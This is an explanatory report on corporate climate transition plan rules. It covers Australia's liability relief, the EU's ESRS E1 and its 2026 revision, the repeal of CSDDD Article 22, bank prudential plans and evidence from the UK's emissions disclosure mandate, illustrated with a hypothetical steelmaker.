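The relief protects statements about a transition plan, scenario analysis or Scope 3 emissions in reports for financial years starting between 1 January 2025 and 31 December 2027. It probably also protects the assumptions behind a plan. It protects other climate statements about the future, such as a forecast of carbon costs, only in reports for financial years starting in 2025.

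Only ASIC or a criminal prosecutor can take legal action over a protected statement, so an investor cannot sue the company, its directors or its auditor on the ground that the statement was misleading. The insurance broker Marsh notes that the restriction is meant to exclude shareholder class actions and third-party greenwashing claims. ASIC can also order a company to substantiate or correct a statement.

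Suppose an Australian steelmaker with a June year-end says in its report for the year starting in July 2026 that it will close a furnace in 2031. If the furnace is still running in 2032, investors cannot sue over that report. If the company repeats the date in its report for the year starting in July 2028, investors can sue over the later report, but they would need to show that the statement was misleading when the company made it.

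Protection also depends on where the statement appears. The company has no protection if it repeats the date in an investor presentation, unless a federal law requires the statement there. A separate transition plan is also unprotected, even if the sustainability report refers readers to it. The relief does not cover information that AASB S2 does not require. The law firm MinterEllison calls the different treatment of identical statements surprising, and notes that ASIC has no power to change it. As in the UK, this discourages companies from putting details in a separate plan.

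The relief covers a fixed period, so companies that start reporting later get less of it. For companies with a June year-end, it protects transition plans in three reports by a large company, two by a medium-sized one and one by a smaller one. Parliament partly addressed this in November 2025. According to BDO's *Limited immunity provisions extended for voluntary sustainability reporting* (2025), a company can now receive the same protection for a report it publishes before it has to. The report must meet all the requirements of AASB S2 and undergo the same audit as a mandatory one.

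The government's main argument for the relief was that companies needed time to "develop experience and practice" before the normal rules applied (Australian Treasury, 2024). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills pointed out that the new reports would contain an unprecedented amount of forward-looking information, and that Scope 3 figures would depend on estimates and other companies' data. Both features would give companies more reason than usual to keep their statements vague.

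EDO, an environmental law organisation, objected in its statement *Treasury Laws Amendment (Financial Market Infrastructure and Other Measures) Bill 2024* that the bill "significantly strengthens entities' protection from liability for greenwashing" when climate action was urgent. In the Senate, opponents tried to shorten and narrow the relief and to remove transition plans from it, but Gilbert + Tobin reports that these amendments failed. The case for removing plans is that a company chooses its own targets and closure dates, so it has less excuse for getting them wrong than for a poor estimate of its suppliers' emissions. But plans also depend on grants, grid connections and prices that the company does not control.

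With private lawsuits excluded, enforcement depends on how much ASIC does. South Korea is easing companies in differently, by suspending penalties for three years, except for greenwashing offences.

It is too early to tell whether the Australian relief has led companies to publish more specific plans. The relief and the mandatory standard began at the same time, so the standard alone could explain the improvement that ASIC found. Reports for years starting in 2028 will be a better test because the protection will have ended. If companies then remove dates and budgets they used to publish, fear of lawsuits would be a likely reason. But some of the largest companies may instead cut details because their auditors cannot verify them. According to Linklaters, assurance rises from limited to reasonable in a company's fourth year of reporting, which for the largest companies is the year the protection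 ends.

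## ESRS E1: disclosing a plan or saying when there will be one

Under IFRS S2, a company without a transition plan can say nothing about it. The EU's climate standard, ESRS E1, requires such a company to state whether it will adopt a plan and, if so, when.

### How the directive and the standard fit together

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which the EU adopted in 2022, determines which companies must publish a sustainability statement and requires them to put it in a dedicated section of their management report. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) determine what goes into the statement. E1 is the standard on climate change, and E1-1 is its disclosure requirement on transition plans. EFRAG, a non-profit association that advises the European Commission, drafts the standards, and the Commission adopts them as a regulation.

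A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries were late in passing theirs. The first companies to report, mostly large listed ones with more than 500 employees, published their statements for the 2024 financial year in 2025.

### Double materiality

A company reports under E1 only if climate change is material to it in at least one of two ways. Climate change is financially material if it creates risks or opportunities that could affect the company's finances, which is the only kind of materiality in the IFRS Foundation's S2. It is also material if the company has significant effects on the climate, which depends on how severe and how likely those effects are.

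The steelmaker in the discussion of S2 that paid nothing for its emissions could argue that they mattered little to investors. Under double materiality it would still have to report, because its emissions are large whether or not it pays for them. A software company with small emissions and a data centre on a flood plain would also have to report, because of the financial risk from flooding.

For climate, the materiality test excludes almost no companies. EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026) examined 905 statements for the 2025 financial year and found that 99 per cent of the companies considered climate change material. Only 41 per cent considered biodiversity material, so companies' judgement matters much more for that topic. *Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (2025), a study by the French financial markets regulator (AMF), found that some companies in the same industry had judged materiality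 very differently.

### What the 2023 version required

EFRAG's *Comparative Table* (2025) reproduces the 2023 text of E1-1, which lists ten items for a company that has a plan. First, the company explains how its emissions targets are compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. It identifies its decarbonisation levers, meaning the kinds of change that will reduce its emissions, such as new technology or different products. It also quantifies the investment and funding that support the plan.

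Suppose the steelmaker with two blast furnaces is an EU company. Its main lever is an electric arc furnace that will replace one of them by the end of 2031 and cut emissions by 1.6 million tonnes a year. It would have to disclose most of this under S2 as well, but E1-1 also covers locked-in emissions, the future emissions that a company's existing assets and products will probably cause. The second blast furnace emits 2 million tonnes a year. If the company expects to run it until the end of 2045, the furnace will emit another 28 million tonnes from 2032 onwards. The company can assess these emissions in words, without publishing the total, but it must explain whether they endanger its targets and what it plans to do about the furnace. Under the UK Taskforce's voluntary headings, it could say only that it was "exploring options" for the furnace.

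The company also discloses whether its board has approved the plan, how the plan fits its strategy and budget, and what progress it has made. The remaining items, which relate to other EU rules, are capital spending on coal, oil and gas, any plans to meet the criteria of the EU Taxonomy (the EU's classification of environmentally sustainable activities), and whether EU rules exclude the company from "Paris-aligned" investment benchmarks.

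A company without a plan only had to say whether it would adopt one and, if so, when. It could lawfully say that it would not. It could also promise a plan by 2027, fail to produce one and give a later date in its next statement, because E1-1 contains no duty to meet the date. Anyone who compared the two statements would see the delay.

The 2023 text did not specify what a company should do if its plan's targets were not compatible with 1.5°C. The company could publish the plan without the required explanation or declare that it had no transition plan. Companies often asked EFRAG what compatibility meant. EFRAG's *Log of amendments of the ESRS Exposure Draft* (2025) records that EFRAG left the term unclarified on the recommendation of the Commission's representatives, because the underlying legislation was still changing.

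### The simplified standard

The Commission adopted a shorter set of standards on 3 July 2026. According to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026), they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September and entered into force on 10 November. Companies must use them for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027 and may use them for 2026.

EFRAG's draft removed 61 per cent of the mandatory datapoints across all the standards, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). E1-1 kept most of its content. The AMF had argued that the requirement needed only targeted changes because reporting on transition plans had already improved. The table compares the 2023 text with the final text in EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026).

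| Subject | 2023 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | How the company's targets are compatible | Whether they are compatible and, if not, how they compare with a reference value |
| Decarbonisation levers | Levers and key actions | Kept |
| Investment | Amounts, with reference to EU Taxonomy figures | Significant amounts, with an indicative range for future years |
| Locked-in emissions | Assessment, and plans for managing high-emission assets | Assessment only |
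| Coal, oil and gas | Capital spending during the year | Kept |
| Taxonomy plans and Paris-aligned benchmarks | Two separate items | Cut |
| Board approval | Whether the board has approved the plan | Kept |
| Assumptions and dependencies | No separate item | Added |
| Progress | Explanation of progress | Kept |
| No plan | Whether and when the company will adopt one | The company must also state that it has none, and a plan without the key features does not count |

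The Commission itself added the duty to disclose when targets fall short of 1.5°C. If the steelmaker's method gives a reference value of a 45 per cent cut by 2032, its emissions that year should be no more than 2.2 million tonnes. Its plan cuts them by 40 per cent, to 2.4 million, so it has to explain the difference. This makes 1.5°C a yardstick for disclosure but not a full adequacy benchmark, since the company can publish the shortfall and leave the plan as it is. The company also chooses the method, so a competitor using another one could have the same emissions and report no shortfall, although both must name their method.

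The new wording on having no plan may matter more. Previously a company could call a statement of ambitions a transition plan and avoid admitting that it had none. The key features of a plan now include targets, levers, actions, funding, board approval and a link to the company's strategy, and a company whose plan lacks them must say it has no qualifying plan. The share of companies reporting a plan could therefore fall when the revised standard becomes mandatory, even if no company abandons its plan.

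The revised standard also bars companies from counting carbon credits towards their emissions targets. A company that only has a target for emissions per unit of output, such as per tonne of steel, must disclose what that target implies for its total emissions, including any increase.

Other changes let companies disclose less. They can limit the investment figures to actions they have already approved and announced, and they need not publish the detailed internal information they use to manage the plan. New provisions across the standards also let them omit information whose disclosure would seriously harm their commercial position. The steelmaker might rely on these provisions to withhold the electricity price it has assumed, arguing that its suppliers could use the figure in negotiations.

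### What companies reported in the first two years

EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) covered 656 statements for the 2024 financial year and found that 55 per cent of companies declared a transition plan for cutting emissions. The share rose to 69 per cent for the 2025 financial year. It also rose by 14 percentage points among the 554 companies included in EFRAG's reviews for both years, so a change in the sample does not explain the increase.

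In the second review, the share of companies that declared a plan varied widely by country and industry. It was 89 per cent in Spain, 85 per cent in France, 95 per cent among real estate companies and 78 per cent among banks. Almost all companies (98 per cent) reported at least one climate target, so roughly three in ten had a target but declared no plan for meeting it.

These figures count the companies that said they had a plan but give little information about what the plans contained. For the first review, EFRAG staff checked 50 statements by hand and found that only a few fully explained all the components of a plan. The list of components came from draft guidance that EFRAG had not approved, so a company could leave some out without breaking the rules. Most companies gave no detailed account of their targets, levers and funding. One logistics company stood out by showing how much each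 lever would contribute to its net-zero target and how much it would invest in the main levers.

Inconsistent figures weaken the evidence on 1.5°C targets. The first review reported that about 70 per cent of companies had compatible targets for 2030 or earlier, covering emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but also that 34 per cent had no clear targets of this kind and 16 per cent had incompatible ones. These shares all come from the same 50 statements but add up to 120 per cent, so at least one must be wrong or refer to a different group of companies. Only about 40 per cent of the companies with compatible targets had extended them to Scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and customers.

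The second review used a stricter measure for the whole sample and found that 57 per cent of companies reported both near-term and long-term targets compatible with 1.5°C. EFRAG did not test whether the targets were compatible. The figure is not necessarily a decline from 70 per cent, because EFRAG now describes the earlier analysis as covering only companies that had disclosed a plan. If so, 70 per cent of them would have been about 39 per cent of all companies. The safer comparison is within the second review, where at least 12 per cent of companies declared a plan without claiming that both sets of targets were compatible.

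EFRAG's reviews have other limits. EFRAG wrote the standards, so it is reviewing the results of its own work. It used generative AI to read the statements, with manual checks. It collected only statements available by 20 April each year, which leaves out companies and countries that publish later.

National regulators' reviews are more independent, but their samples are smaller or less representative. The AMF read the first statements of 20 large French companies and found transition plans more consistent than under the previous reporting rules. Some companies said they could not yet publish a plan, and several described the investment figures as highly uncertain. Some had also revised or dropped long-term goals such as net zero in favour of nearer, more concrete targets. The AMF did not assess whether the new headings had led these companies to give up promises they had no way of keeping,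 or whether the companies had become less ambitious.

European regulators examined the content of 367 sustainability statements in 2025 and took action against 109 companies, according to Paperjam's *Fix annual reports, Esma warns listed companies*. They oversee about 2,000 listed companies. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, coordinates the national ones. Its *Report on 2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* (2026) says that regulators choose companies partly because they seem likely to have made mistakes, so the 30 per cent action rate can't be applied to all statements.

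Climate was the most common problem. Hogan Lovells' *ESMA publishes 2025 report on EU corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* puts E1 at 40 per cent of the actions taken under the new standards, but E1 covers emissions data and other climate disclosures as well as plans. Regulators almost always let companies correct the problem in a future statement, since both the companies and the rules were new. A company that left out its locked-in emissions in 2025 therefore risked little more than having to add them a year later.

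### What an auditor can conclude about a plan

The CSRD requires an auditor or another independent checker to give limited assurance that the sustainability statement complies with the standards. Under the original directive, the Commission was to set standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if it found moving to that level feasible. The EU dropped that move in the Omnibus I directive of February 2026, which also repealed the duty to carry out a plan. Australia still plans to move to reasonable assurance.

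An auditor can check much of the steelmaker's plan. Board minutes will show whether the directors approved it, and the budget will show whether they have set aside the money. The auditor can recalculate the base-year emissions and check that the company applied its stated method when comparing its target with 1.5°C. The auditor can also compare the plan with the financial accounts. If the accounts spread the cost of the old blast furnace over a life ending in 2040, but the plan has it closing in 2031, at least one of the documents needs correcting or explaining.

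But no auditor can conclude, at any level of assurance, that the furnace will close on time, because that depends on outside events and on the decisions of future managers. The auditor can check whether the company has a reasonable basis for its assumptions and has disclosed them. Reasonable assurance would require more thorough work on the same questions, and would add the most confidence in the figures for past emissions and progress.

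The auditor also does not decide whether the plan is ambitious enough. If the steelmaker discloses a target that falls short of 1.5°C and explains the gap properly, its statement complies. A company that truthfully says it has no plan and does not intend to adopt one can receive the same clean conclusion as a company with a detailed plan.

The AMF looked at 91 assurance reports on large French companies and found very few in which the auditor had qualified the conclusion. Every statement in EFRAG's reviews had also been assured, including the 50 among which full explanations of a plan were rare. An unqualified conclusion therefore does not show that the plan is thorough.

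Assurance can also make statements longer, if a cautious checker encourages a company to include anything that might conceivably be material. The EU wanted the revised standards to reduce this risk. Under the revised standards, companies "shall not" report immaterial information, with some exceptions, whereas under EFRAG's draft they were only not required to report it.

### Who still has to report

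The original CSRD would eventually have applied to every large company in the EU, meaning any that met two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover and more than €25 million in assets. Smaller listed companies would have followed. Omnibus I limits the duty to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the change into national law (Latham & Watkins, *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, 2026).

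The main argument for the change is cost. The Commission set out to cut the burden of these rules by at least 25 per cent, according to Loyens & Loeff (2025), and a company that no longer has to report saves the whole cost of reporting. Smaller suppliers benefit too. Large customers had been asking them for data for their own statements, and the new law protects companies with up to 1,000 employees from excessive requests. The first statements were also hard to use. Those in EFRAG's first review averaged 115 pages, and the longest ran to about 440. The AMF found that the volume of data made the overall picture hard to see.

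That last complaint is a better argument for shorter statements than for fewer of them, and the revised standards already deal with length. EFRAG estimated that its draft would cut reporting costs by an average of 34 per cent over five years for the companies that remain in scope. With the effect on their suppliers included, the estimated saving is about €4.7 billion between 2027 and 2031. Forvis Mazars is more cautious, and expects the burden to fall proportionally less than the number of datapoints. EFRAG could describe the loss to readers of the statements only in words, so it cannot be compared directly with the savings.

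Neither threshold measures a company's effect on the climate. A cement maker with 800 employees, €600 million in turnover and emissions of 3 million tonnes a year is now exempt, while a consulting firm with 5,000 employees and the same turnover is not. If the purpose is to reveal plans for cutting emissions, a threshold based on emissions would select companies better, although someone would first have to measure each company's emissions.

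Opponents also criticised how the Commission had prepared the change. The EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found in November 2025 that the Commission had bypassed important steps in its own procedures, including an impact assessment and consultation. Loyens & Loeff note that this finding may not invalidate the law. The think tank E3G accepted some of the simplification. Its *Consultation technical response to the draft revised ESRS Delegated Act* strongly supported keeping the core of the transition plan requirement, but objected to an unconditional relief that would let companies leave out information they could easily obtain.

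Exempt companies can still report voluntarily, and some may do so because banks or customers want the information. Early evidence suggests that others will stop. In 2025, many companies published statements even though their countries had not yet passed the national law requiring them. A year later, 102 of the 656 companies in EFRAG's first review were missing from the second. EFRAG may not have found some statements by its April cut-off, but it also reports that companies in countries without the law had stopped publishing assured statements.

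## The EU due diligence directive: a duty to carry out a plan, repealed in 2026

Under ESRS E1, a company can state that it has no transition plan and does not intend to adopt one. A second EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), adopted in June 2024, would have removed that option for large companies. The directive mainly requires companies to look for and address harm to people and the environment in their own operations and supply chains. Article 22 added a separate duty to adopt a climate transition plan and carry it out. Buser (2024), in *Protecting the climate through EU supply chain legislation*, counts such laws among richer countries' attempts to close the gap between what climate agreements promise and what happens.

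Article 22 was in force for less than 20 months, and no company ever had to comply with it.

### What Article 22 required

*Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. The Commission expected it to cover about 6,000 EU companies and 900 foreign ones. Each had to "adopt and put into effect" a plan that aimed, "through best efforts", to make its business model and strategy compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C and with the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050.

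Baker McKenzie's *The CS3D's obligation on climate change* (2024) treats adopting the plan and carrying it out as two separate obligations. According to Rocha's *The EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, the Commission's 2022 proposal contained only the first. The final text combined the three strongest kinds of duty: to have a plan, to follow it, and to make it good enough, judged against a 1.5°C benchmark.

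The plan had to contain targets based on conclusive scientific evidence for 2030 and for every five years until 2050. Where appropriate, these had to include absolute targets for each significant category of emissions, including Scope 3. The company also had to describe its decarbonisation levers and main actions, explain and quantify the investment behind them, and describe its board's role.

Most of this matches E1-1, but the five-year steps would have affected the steelmaker that plans to replace one of its two blast furnaces by the end of 2031. Its 2035 target would have reflected the resulting 40 per cent cut. It would also have needed targets for 2040 and 2045. It expects to run the second furnace until the end of 2045, so it could hardly have set those targets without deciding what to do about that furnace.

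Companies had to update the plan every 12 months and describe their progress towards the targets. The benchmark limited how far an update could weaken the plan, because the revised version still had to aim at 1.5°C.

A company that reported a transition plan under the reporting directive (the CSRD) counted as having adopted one, as did a subsidiary covered by its parent's reported plan. Companies therefore did not have to write two plans, but they still had to carry out the plan they had. The rule might have weakened the benchmark, since a company could have argued that reporting any plan was enough, even one that fell short of the 1.5°C target.

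### Effort and result

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result from an obligation of means, or effort. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by Friday has an obligation of result, and breaks it if the parcel arrives on Saturday. A doctor's promise of proper treatment is an obligation of means, which is not broken merely because the patient stays ill.

In December 2023, the EU's negotiators agreed that Article 22 would require companies to make "best efforts" to carry out their plans. Recital 73, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a directive, explained that this was an obligation of means, so a company could miss its targets without breaking the law if it had made those efforts. Supervisors were to take account of the company's progress and the complexity of the transition.

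Suppose the steelmaker promised to cut its emissions from 4 million tonnes to 2.4 million by 2032, but they are still at 4 million that year. It may have ordered the new electric arc furnace on time, only for the grid operator to connect the site two years late. Or the board may have spent the money on dividends. The company breaches a duty of result in both cases, but it breaches a duty of effort only in the second. If instead demand for steel collapses and emissions fall to 2.4 million tonnes although the company has built nothing, it meets a duty of result but probably breaches a duty of effort.

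A duty of effort is fairer to a company whose plan depends on grants and grid connections, but a breach is harder to prove. A supervisor could show from emissions figures alone that the steelmaker had missed its target, but would need budgets, board minutes and letters to the grid operator to show that it hadn't tried to meet it.

It was also somewhat unclear how much the words "best efforts" covered. In Article 22 they apply to the plan's aim, and nothing similar qualifies the duty to carry the plan out. A strict supervisor could have argued that a company had to take the actions in its plan however difficult they were, and that best efforts were enough only for the 1.5°C outcome. Recital 73 points towards a more lenient reading, in which best efforts were enough for the actions too, but no court had ruled on the question before the duty was repealed.

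### What supervisors could examine

Each member state had to appoint an authority to supervise compliance with the directive, including Article 22. But the directive required the authority to supervise the "adoption and design" of the plan, and did not mention its execution. The authority's explicit power to demand information applied to the due diligence articles, not to Article 22.

On a narrow reading, the authority could have checked whether the steelmaker's plan had 2035 targets and a budget, but not whether the company was building the furnace. On a broader reading, it could have checked both, because failing to put a plan into effect was a breach of the national rules, and the authority could investigate any possible breach, order the company to end it and impose a fine. The drafters seem to have known that these rules might need more work, because they told the Commission to review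 the rules on carrying out plans, and the supervisors' powers over them, by July 2030.

Member states had to set the maximum fine at 5 per cent or more of a company's worldwide turnover. If the steelmaker sells its 2 million tonnes of steel at €700 a tonne, its turnover is €1.4 billion, and the maximum fine would be at least €70 million. On Coglianese and Lazer's model, a single €70 million fine would not change the steelmaker's decision if the new furnace would leave it €200 million worse off. An order to act, with further fines for ignoring it, might change that decision.

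Anyone with objective grounds to believe that a company was breaking the rules could report it to the authority, which had to assess the complaint and explain its conclusion. The directive's right to compensation did not cover Article 22, so a flooded homeowner could not have used it to claim damages from the steelmaker for neglecting its plan.

### How the EU removed the duty

The repeal took a year and formed part of Omnibus I, the package that also narrowed the CSRD. The positions differed as follows.

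| Text | Must a company adopt a plan? | Must it carry the plan out? | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive of June 2024 | Yes | Yes | Compatible with 1.5°C, through best efforts |
| Commission proposal, February 2025 | Yes | No, but the plan lists actions planned and taken | Unchanged |
| Council position, June 2025 | Yes, after two optional years | No, but the plan outlines actions | Contributes to the Paris goals, through reasonable efforts |
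| Parliament position, November 2025 | No | No | None |
| Final directive, February 2026 | No | No | None |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 26 February, described its change to Article 22 as a matter of legal clarity and alignment with the CSRD. It still called for "a clear obligation to adopt such a plan". In April the EU postponed the directive's first start date by a year, to July 2028, to leave time for negotiation.

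National governments, which negotiate in the Council, disagreed about Article 22. Several wanted to keep its obligations and several others wanted to delete it, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a note to ambassadors dated 21 June. The compromise draft kept the duty to adopt a plan but weakened almost all the related requirements. It made the list of the plan's contents optional and defined "reasonable efforts" as the steps a diligent person would take, taking account of best industry practice and proportionality. The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2025), which announced the agreed position two days after the note, added that supervisors could advise companies on designing and implementing their plans.

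Parliament went further and voted on 13 November to remove the duty. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December, according to Matheson's *EU's revised sustainability reporting and due diligence rules agreed*. The deal removed the duty, as Parliament had wanted, and a comparison by Preferred by Nature (2025), a non-profit that works on sustainable supply chains, marks the transition plan rule as "Requirement eliminated". Parliament approved the text on 16 December, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements* (2025). The Council formally approved it on 24 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Reporting and due diligence obligations*. Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) gives 26 February as the publication date and 18 March as the date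 of entry into force.

The rest of the due diligence directive remains but applies to fewer companies. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, so the steelmaker's turnover alone would exempt it. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* puts the new maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Companies must start their due diligence on 26 July 2029 and report on it from January 2030, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update*. Companies still within the CSRD must report their transition plan under E1-1 or disclose that they have none.

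### Cost, overlap and legal uncertainty

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the official reasons for the repeal in two sentences. It states that the rules on transition plans "have been deemed to be disproportionate", mainly because of the administrative burden on companies and supervisors, and could lead to legal uncertainty.

The argument about cost goes back to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". Business associations made the same complaint to the Commission and added that the directive might expose companies to more lawsuits. The Commission cited high energy prices, trade tensions and lighter rules in other major economies.

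Draghi criticised the framework as a whole, and in his report he asked legislators to take more account of company size. The EU did that by raising the threshold to 5,000 employees. The repealing directive justifies the higher threshold partly by saying that the very largest companies have the most resources for due diligence, which makes it harder to argue that those same companies could not afford to prepare a transition plan. Carrying out a plan can cost far more than writing one, since it may require buying a new furnace, but the official text cites the administrative burden and does not mention investment.

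Overlap is a weaker argument for repeal. The contents of the two plans were similar, but a company that reported a plan under the CSRD had already met the Article 22 duty to adopt one, so repeal saved little duplicate writing. Repeal did remove the duties to have a plan and carry it out, and the supervision of both, which the CSRD lacked. If the problem had been inconsistent wording, the Commission's proposal would have solved it.

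The objection about legal uncertainty is stronger. The Council's draft pointed out how difficult it is for a single company to translate a global temperature goal into specific steps for its own business. Under E1, companies choose their own method for comparing their targets with 1.5°C. That freedom is tolerable in a disclosure rule, but much less so when a fine of 5 per cent of turnover may depend on the result. The original timetable added to the uncertainty, because the Commission's guidance on transition plans was due by 26 July 2027, the day the largest companies were to start complying.

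Still, the Council's draft addressed this without repealing the duty. It referred companies to science-based pathways for their sectors, provided for guidance on using them, and would have required each plan to be judged on the information available when the company wrote it.

The EU was also under pressure from the United States, its largest trading partner. In a joint statement on 21 August 2025, quoted in a briefing by the Japanese exchange group JPX (2025), the EU promised to try to ensure that the CSDDD and the CSRD would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. The statement also mentioned changes to climate transition obligations. The Commission had proposed weakening Article 22 six months earlier, so American pressure cannot explain why the process began, though it may have made full repeal easier.

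### Objections to the repeal

A group of legal academics criticized even the Commission's milder proposal. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Legal academics express concern about the weakening of Article 22 CSDDD* reproduces their four objections: states would fail to meet their legal obligation to regulate corporate emissions, the EU's internal market would fragment, companies that disclosed plans without carrying them out could face more liability, and the transition would be more disorderly and costly.

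The objection about follow-through fits the steelmaker's position after the repeal quite well. The company can publish the 2031 closure date, do nothing, report each year that it has made no progress, and still comply with E1. An investor might sue on the ground that the company never meant what it published, but Article 22 would have made neglecting the plan a breach whether or not anyone had been misled.

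Fragmentation is a real possibility, because the repealing directive leaves member states free to adopt stricter rules to protect the climate. If one country required companies to carry out plans and its neighbour did not, competing steelmakers would face different costs. But that would take new national laws in countries whose governments had just agreed to drop the EU version. The more immediate inequality is between companies in the same market. Civil society groups told the Commission that progressive companies should not be treated less favourably than others. A steelmaker that pays for a new furnace now competes with one that has no duty to do anything similar. Article 22 would have partly corrected this. Some of the companies and other groups that the Commission consulted opposed reopening the directive at all, because they wanted stable rules.

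The academics' argument about states' obligations became more prominent after the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. ClientEarth's *The Omnibus I Negotiations in light of the ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2025) argued that the EU and its members would breach their legal obligations if they removed or weakened Article 22. *Letter from legal scholars on Art. 22 CSDDD* (2025) cited a judgment against Switzerland in which the European Court of Human Rights held that states need a regulatory framework capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

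These rulings oblige states to regulate effectively, but it is much less clear that they require this particular rule. In their own letter, the scholars call a strong Article 22 "an important contribution" to fulfilling the duty. The EU already caps emissions from steelworks and power stations and makes their operators surrender a permit for each tonne. A steelmaker would have faced Article 22 on top of this direct regulation. The article would have mattered more for a clothing retailer whose emissions come mostly from factories outside the EU, which the cap does not cover.

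### A duty with no track record

When the Commission proposed the change, it noted that it could not evaluate the directive because companies had not yet applied it. It also did not carry out a full impact assessment, because it considered competitiveness too urgent. No company had adopted a plan under Article 22, and no authority had reviewed one. The repeal therefore provides no evidence on whether a duty to carry out a plan works, including whether it would have cut emissions, or whether its benefits exceed its costs.

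The repeal is better evidence about the politics of such a duty than about its effects. The Commission, the Council and Parliament disagreed about whether companies should have to adopt a plan, but none of them defended the duty to carry it out. The disclosure rule survived in a shorter form and for fewer companies. The long delay before the duty was due to apply probably made it more vulnerable, since its opponents had time to organise and its supporters had no results to point to. This is one case, from a year when the EU was cutting many kinds of regulation, so similar duties will not necessarily be repealed.

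Any effect Article 22 had would have come from companies preparing for it. It was still law throughout 2025, when the share of companies declaring a plan under E1 rose, and some of them may have written plans because they expected to need them. A fall in the share after the repeal would not prove that they did, because the revised E1 also defines a plan more strictly.

### The plans banks still have to make

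A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm, notes that the EU also has transition plan rules for particular sectors. The most developed are for banks. In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Capital Requirements Directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026. It requires a bank's board to draw up a plan for the financial risks from environmental, social and governance factors, and to monitor how the bank implements it. The plan must set quantifiable targets and cover the risks from the move to climate neutrality by 2050.

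These are called prudential plans because their purpose is to keep the bank sound. Suppose a bank has lent the steelmaker €400 million, repayable in 2036. If the new furnace is late and the price of emission permits rises, the steelmaker may be unable to repay. The bank's plan might set a target for the share of its steel loans that goes to companies with funded plans to cut emissions. Banking supervisors examine the plan in their regular review of the bank. If they think it leaves too much risk, they can require changes to the bank's strategy or risk management, and ask for stronger targets and actions. This gives them a clearer power over how plans are carried out than Article 22 gave its supervisors.

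A bank can reduce its own risk without reducing emissions, for example by shortening a steelmaker's loan to end in 2030 or by charging a higher interest rate. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, do not require banks to stop lending to high-emission industries. Banks' plans also do not have to pass a 1.5°C test.

That narrower purpose is probably the main reason they survived. Omnibus I did not amend the banking directive, and a legislator who wants to cut climate regulation can still want banks to avoid bad loans. Enforcement was also easier to arrange, because supervisors already visited banks, demanded internal documents and ordered changes, whereas the CSDDD required member states to appoint authorities for a new task. The banks' duty may still change. The directive that repealed Article 22 also calls on EU institutions to consider adapting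 sustainability requirements for the financial sector, including supervisors' expectations of banks, to align them with the reduced reporting rules.

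## Whether mandatory climate reporting changed what companies did

*Varieties of Green Transition Planning* (2026) calls the EU's repealed Article 22 arguably the only regulation in the world that required companies to plan for the transition. Evidence on how companies respond to a legal duty therefore has to come from weaker rules. The duty to report emissions is older and simpler, and economists have studied it for several years. The main studies found that companies, factories or power stations with a reporting duty cut their emissions, or emissions per unit of output, by 7 or 8 per cent compared with similar ones without one. It is less clear how long the cuts lasted and how much of the pollution moved elsewhere.

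### The UK's 2013 emissions rule

A fall in emissions after a new rule proves little by itself, because fuel prices, recessions and other laws also affect emissions. Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 85 at companies under the new rule, and from 100 to 93 at similar companies outside it. In a difference-in-differences study, researchers subtract the second fall from the first and attribute the 8-point difference to the rule, assuming that without it both groups would have changed by the same amount.

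Since 2013, listed UK companies have had to disclose in their annual reports their direct emissions (Scope 1) and the emissions from producing the energy they buy (Scope 2). *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies in other western European countries between 2009 and 2018. It used data from the EU's carbon market, which required operators to measure each factory's direct emissions and have them independently verified both before and after the UK rule took effect. The UK companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others. Their emissions relative to sales fell by about 10 per cent, so the drop did not come only from producing less, and their profit margins did not change significantly.

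The size of the effect is surprising because the rule revealed little new about direct emissions. Anyone could already look up each factory's emissions in a public EU register. The rule made companies add up those figures and publish the total where their shareholders would see it.

With only 24 UK companies, a few unusual ones could affect the result. The result also depends on how the study treats closures. Downar and colleagues left out factories that shut down, because a company may close a factory for reasons unrelated to reporting. When they counted both temporary and permanent shutdowns as responses to the rule, the estimated cut rose to about a quarter. In an earlier version of the paper, they had estimated the cut at 14 to 18 per cent.

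The effect also seems to have faded. The UK companies' emissions dropped as soon as the rule applied and stayed lower for two years, but then the two groups converged. Witney (2026), in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, reviewed the UK studies and described the cuts as "one-off but persistent". The year-by-year figures fit "one-off" better than "persistent". However, the groups may have converged because the other companies caught up, not because the UK companies slipped back. Large companies elsewhere in the EU came under a broader non-financial reporting rule from 2017, which might explain part of the later convergence.

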